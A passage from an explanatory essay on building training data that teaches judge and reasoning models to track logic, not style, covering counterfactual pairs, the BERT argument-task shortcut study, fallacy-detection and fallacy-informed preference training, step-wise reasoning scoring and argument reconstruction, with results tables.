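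Such a test wouldn't require fine-tuning. Researchers could have several judge models rank the LMCA critiques, keep only the pairs that all the judges put in the same order, and check how often the experts ranked those pairs the other way. The judges' agreement would be a poor guide to good reasoning if, on pairs where the clearer or longer critique was the weaker one, they were wrong about as often after this filtering as before it.

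## Training data that separate logic from style

A developer could add examples in which the style stays the same and the logic changes, instead of discarding discordant pairs as an agreement filter does. Style can't predict the labels of these examples, so a model has to learn to predict them from something else.

### Changing the logic and keeping the style

A counterfactual pair consists of two texts that differ in the quality that the label describes and as little as possible otherwise. For example, one critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument could say "the first premise is a moral claim in disguise" and another could say "the second premise is a moral claim in disguise". They have the same tone and layout and almost the same length, but only the second is right.

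A judge model could still fit this pair by learning to prefer any critique that mentions the second premise. The developer would also need pairs about arguments with the hidden moral claim in the first premise, so that neither "first" nor "second" predicts the label.

Suppose a judge model could label 800 of 1,000 training critiques correctly from their tone alone, and the developer adds 500 counterfactual pairs. The two critiques in each pair have the same tone but opposite labels, so judging by tone gets exactly one of them right. The accuracy of judging by tone falls to 65% over all 2,000 critiques, while judging by the reasoning would be right every time. Counterfactual pairs weaken the link between tone and label but can't remove it, whereas discordant pairs, in which the plainer argument is better, can. If the more polished argument is better in 800 of 1,000 preference pairs, adding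 600 discordant pairs makes it better in 800 of 1,600, so polish no longer predicts which argument is better.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) uses simple linear models to analyse why counterfactual edits help. When a relevant and an irrelevant feature are correlated in the data, a model that measures the relevant one with noise can improve its accuracy by also using the irrelevant one. The more noise there is, the more the model should rely on the irrelevant feature. A model that detects the quality of reasoning poorly can therefore judge arguments more accurately by also using style, if the two are correlated. Editors can break that correlation by changing an argument's logic and keeping everything else the same.

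An early test of the method, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), used a simpler task than judging arguments. A model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A small network that saw only the second sentence got 69% of the labels right, even though the correct label depends on both sentences. After retraining on data that included edited examples, it got 44% right.

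Adding edited examples to the training data also raised scores on edited test examples more than adding a much larger amount of ordinary data. A model trained on 8,300 examples, some of them edited, scored 67.1% on edited test examples. Models trained only on unedited examples scored 55.4% with 8,300 examples and 64.3% with 500,000. On unedited test examples, the model trained on edits scored lowest, at 73.5%, compared with 77.8% for the model trained on 8,300 unedited examples and 90.4% for the one trained on 500,000. Shortcuts in the unedited training data may explain some of that difference, because they may also work on the unedited test data.

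### Word cues in an argument test

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task shows how easily relying on word cues can look like reasoning. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, only one of which lets the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

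Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT, a language model from 2018. In its best run, BERT got 77% of the questions right, close to the 80% that untrained people averaged. But when they trained and tested it on the two assumptions without the claim or the reason, it got up to 71% right. One useful cue was the word "not". In 64% of questions, only one assumption contained it, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time.

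They then balanced the test by adding a copy of each question with the opposite claim. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes correct. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone could not predict the answer. BERT averaged 50% on the balanced test and never got above 53%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their result shows that what BERT had learned from about 1,200 training questions was useless without the cues, but it doesn't show what BERT or a better model could have learned from balanced training data.

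*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reports that its models did no better than guessing after mirrored questions were added to balance the training data. BERT, a more complex model, did beat chance after similar training, but Niven and Kao attribute this to cues that combine words from the claim and the assumption. The Google question may contain such a cue. In both versions, the claim and the assumption that goes with it either both contain "not" or both lack it. Balancing each word separately does not remove such combinations.

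### Matched pairs for detecting fallacies

*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) trains a fallacy detector on counterfactual pairs. Because of shortcut learning, earlier detectors often flagged valid arguments that had an authoritative tone or contained words such as "therefore".

GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs, each with a valid argument and a fallacious one on the same topic. In one pair, the valid argument is "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry", and the fallacious one ends "so he must be a terrible guitar player". Singh reviewed all the pairs. Two raters also labelled the 100 arguments in 50 of the pairs and agreed on 84.

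Singh then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model that classifies text, on a collection of news comments called CoCoLoFa. One version was trained only on the comments. Two others were also trained on the pairs, one of them once and the other three times. The test set contained 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the valid ones included phrases that often mislead detectors, such as "experts say". Singh also tested two Llama models without fine-tuning them.

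| Model | Valid arguments flagged as fallacious | Fallacies missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, comments only | 64.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| DeBERTa, pairs seen once | 36.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| DeBERTa, pairs seen three times | 26.7% | 4.7% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple question | 54.0% | 1.3% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clearer instruction | 9.3% | 2.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simple question | 74.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
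| Llama 3.3 70B, clearer instruction | 18.7% | 1.3% | 90.0% |

Training with the pairs cut false alarms from 96 to 40 of the 150 valid arguments. The detector also missed fewer fallacies, so it wasn't just calling more arguments valid. Its performance on ordinary CoCoLoFa comments hardly changed.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Singh trained each version only once, so the size of the improvement could depend partly on the random starting point. Singh also collected the test set, using keyword searches such as "is this a fallacy?", and lightly paraphrased it. The same test set was used to decide how often to show the detector the pairs, though this choice made little difference. The detector made 54 mistakes after seeing the pairs once and 47 after seeing them three times.

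The experiment also didn't include a comparison with 1,406 unmatched arguments by GPT-4. Adding any balanced set of valid and fallacious arguments might have reduced false alarms, so it's unclear how much the matching helped.

The examples in the paper aren't perfectly matched either. The valid argument about hunger uses "probably", while the fallacious one uses "must". In another pair, about a plant that died, only the fallacious argument contains "must". The word also appears in a fallacy that the detector caught in the test set (vitamins "must have cured me"). Singh argues that the training pairs and test arguments share only common function words, but "must" is one of those words. If the pattern is common in the 703 pairs, the detector may have learned to flag overconfident conclusions, which would often be reasonable but wouldn't require following the argument.

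The Llama results are better evidence for the view that models already have much of the judgement they need. The simple prompt asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy. The clearer one defined "valid" as logically sound reasoning and asked the model to choose between two labels. It cut the smaller model's false alarm rate from 54.0% to 9.3%, lower than the fine-tuned detector's. Singh argues for fine-tuning because users write unpredictable prompts, but a developer labelling training data can choose the prompt.

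### Fallacies as rejected answers

Developers can also use fallacies to train a model that writes arguments. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2025) took 1,968 short arguments from an existing dataset. For each one, ChatGPT wrote four fallacious arguments that took the same side on the same topic, drawn from 13 types of fallacy. The researchers paired each fallacious argument with the original and always marked the original as better, which gave them 7,872 preference pairs.

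They first trained Llama-2 and Mistral models, each with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the original arguments. They then trained them on the pairs with a relative of direct preference optimisation and added a classification task. A small extra layer reads the writing model's internal activations and predicts whether a text is fallacious and, if so, which type of fallacy it contains. If A is the preferred argument and B is a rejected one with fallacy type k, this part of training maximises

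sum of [ w₀ × log p₀(A) + wₖ × log pₖ(B) ]

Here p₀(A) is the probability that the layer assigns to A being free of fallacies, and pₖ(B) is the probability it assigns to B having fallacy type k. The weight wₖ is the share of rejected arguments with that type, so common fallacies count for more, and w₀ equals the smallest of these shares. The full method, called fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), maximises

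preference objective + λ × classification objective

with λ set to 0.3. A higher λ reduced fallacies further but made the arguments worse overall.

GPT-4 then checked arguments on 400 test topics for fallacies. The "other fallacies" columns subtract faulty generalisations from the total.

| Training | Llama-2: all fallacies | Faulty generalisation | Other fallacies | Mistral: all fallacies | Faulty generalisation | Other fallacies |
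|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0% | 32.5% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 31.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 33.75% | 24.0% | 9.75% |
| Preference part of FIPO alone | 28.0% | 19.25% | 8.75% | 30.0% | 22.25% | 7.75% |
| FIPO | 17.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 19.5% | 9.5% | 10.0% |

The Llama-2 model's fallacy rate fell the most, by 17.5 percentage points, which halved it. All of that drop came from faulty generalisations, the type with the largest weight in training, while other fallacies became slightly more common. On 100 topics from a different debate collection, the overall rate fell from 58% to 45%, but faulty generalisations rose from 17% to 18%. The reduction in faulty generalisations therefore didn't carry over to the new topics, and the 13-point overall drop could be partly chance because it was measured on only 100 arguments.

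GPT-4's verdicts are also hard to check. The majority agreed with GPT-4 95.5% of the time when people saw its verdict and could agree or disagree. But when people classified 200 arguments themselves, a majority chose the same category for only 47%. Seeing GPT-4's verdict may have made people more likely to agree with it.

In a separate human evaluation, crowd workers compared the Llama-2 models' arguments with those from the version trained only by imitation. They preferred FIPO's argument in 46% of cases and the imitation-only version's in 23%, and called the rest ties. The model trained with only the preference part of FIPO won more often (50.3%) but also lost more often (40.3%). The instructions emphasised whether an argument addressed the topic and took the right side, so these results are weak evidence of how logical the arguments were.

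The preferred and rejected texts probably also differ in style. ChatGPT wrote every rejected argument and none of the preferred ones, so a model could fit all the labels by learning to recognise ChatGPT's writing. On the topic "urbanisation is terrible for the planet", for example, the preferred argument is "Urbanization increases pollution." The rejected one is a longer sentence that presents a choice between destroying the planet and hindering economic growth. A small classifier separated the preferred and rejected arguments with over 95% accuracy, although people found it hard to agree on fallacies. Mouchel and colleagues took this accuracy as a reason to trust the classifier, but it could also mean that the two groups differ clearly in style.

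They acknowledge that they only assumed the preferred arguments were free of fallacies. The models trained to imitate those arguments produced fallacies about a third of the time, which casts some doubt on the assumption. Having one model write both sides, as Singh did, would at least stop authorship from predicting the label.

### Scoring relevance and coherence separately

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, select examples of good reasoning instead of writing bad ones. Their method, Causal Stepwise Evaluation (CaSE), has a judge model score each step of a solution for relevance (whether it addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether it follows from the earlier steps). The judge sees only the problem and the steps so far, so a correct final answer can't make a weak step look better.

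Six experts in maths education labelled solutions to check the judges. With the later steps hidden, GPT-4o matched their labels for relevance and coherence on 84% to 92% of steps. It did about as well on these qualities when given the whole solution, so hiding the later steps mostly helped weaker judges and judgements of correctness.

Do and colleagues then took a pool of 159,000 solutions written by Google's Gemini and selected 1,000 in which every step passed on both qualities. They compared these with s1K, 1,000 solutions that other researchers had selected from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality.

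| Model size | Correct answers, s1K → CaSE | Coherent solutions, s1K → CaSE | Relevant solutions, s1K → CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.7% → 18.9% | 30.0% → 36.7% | 36.7% → 42.2% |
| 8 billion | 18.9% → 24.4% | 40.0% → 41.1% | 47.8% → 45.6% |
| 32 billion | 30.0% → 36.7% | 46.7% → 53.3% | 46.7% → 60.0% |

The scores appear to come from 30 competition problems, so the largest gain in correct answers would be only two problems. The coherence and relevance results are also partly circular, because CaSE both selected the training data and scored the trained models. The number of correct answers is a more independent measure, and it rose for all three model sizes.

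For arguments, relevance and coherence cover much of what makes reasoning cogent, but not whether the premises are believable. Requiring every step to pass could also favor short texts. If each step has an independent 95% chance of passing, a 10-step argument passes 60% of the time and a 40-step argument only 13%.

### Reconstructing arguments

Another way to make style less useful is to train a model to strip it out. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 3,175 arguments, each paired with a list of its premises, including any left unstated, and its conclusion.

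Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reconstructions through a repeated process:

1. It checks the argument for fallacies and drafts a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. It translates the draft into formal logic, and a logic program checks whether the conclusion follows and removes unused premises. Arguments with formal fallacies skip this check, because they are invalid by definition.
3. It translates the result back into English and judges whether this is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If not, the process starts again with feedback.

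For example, one argument is that if we allow contraception, we should also allow abortion, because both prevent a potential human being from developing. The first draft relied on a premise about any practice with that effect. The judge rejected this premise because it would also cover celibacy, so the next draft covered only contraception and abortion.

A reconstruction can be logically valid even if the original argument is bad, because almost any argument becomes valid after adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Adding this premise makes the questionable step explicit, so a reader or model can assess it.

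Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the reconstructions and then on each of seven tasks that involve judging arguments or reasoning. Both models scored higher on all seven than models trained only on the task, by averages of 3.6 and 2.4 points. The larger model's score rose from 54.7 to 62.9 on legal arguments, a test with only 98 questions, but just from 92.5% to 92.9% on predicting which argument crowd workers found more convincing.

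Some of the improvement came from training on more arguments. On a logical reasoning test, the smaller model scored 74.1% without extra training, 78.3% after training on the arguments alone and 79.0% after training on the reconstructions. On legal arguments, the same model scored 47.2, 48.6 and 58.5, so reconstruction itself seems to have helped there.

The larger model also scored 92.6% on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Ryu and colleagues cite the original version of that task, so word cues may have contributed to this score. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) had already included both the original and balanced versions in its benchmark, and using both would be a better test.

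Training on reconstructions of fallacious arguments as well made the models worse at the later tasks. Ryu and colleagues suggest this is because those tasks contain few fallacies. The reconstructions didn't label arguments as good or bad, so the result doesn't show that labelled fallacies would be harmful.

### Comparison with agreement filtering

| Method | Main cost | Who or what decides which reasoning is sound | Surface features a model could still use |
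|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | A second ranking, plus the discarded data | The people or models that rank the texts | Anything both rankings favour |
| Counterfactual pairs | Writing and checking both texts | The writer who introduces the flaw, and the checkers | Words that differ within pairs, such as "must" |
| FIPO | Four generated fallacies per argument | The instruction to write a fallacy | Anything typical of ChatGPT's writing |
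| CaSE | A score for every step on each quality | A judge model, tested against experts | Features common to the selected texts |
| Argument reconstruction | Repeated calls to a strong model | A logic program and a judge model, which don't assess whether premises are true | Any feature that predicts labels in later training |

Counterfactual pairs have an advantage over rater labels because a writer who deliberately breaks one step knows where the mistake is, while a rater has to find it. This works only if the original argument was sound and the edit broke it. Language models can probably meet both conditions for simple fallacies, but they are less reliable for philosophical critiques, as Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia shows. Experts would need about 120 to 350 hours to check 703 pairs of critiques, at the 5 to 15 minutes per critique that Cooper and colleagues report. An agreement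 filter needs no expert time if ordinary raters or judge models supply both rankings.

The two methods can also work together. Suppose the ordinary raters from the earlier illustration compare two arguments, one of which has 1 point more substance. If the arguments' surface features are equal, each rater prefers the better-reasoned one about 74% of the time, and two raters who agree are right about 89% of the time. But if the better-reasoned argument is 1 point less polished, each rater prefers it only 26% of the time, and two raters who agree are right only 11% of the time. An agreement filter is therefore much safer on pairs with matched style, where it removes careless mistakes and the raters' shared taste for polish can't affect their choice.
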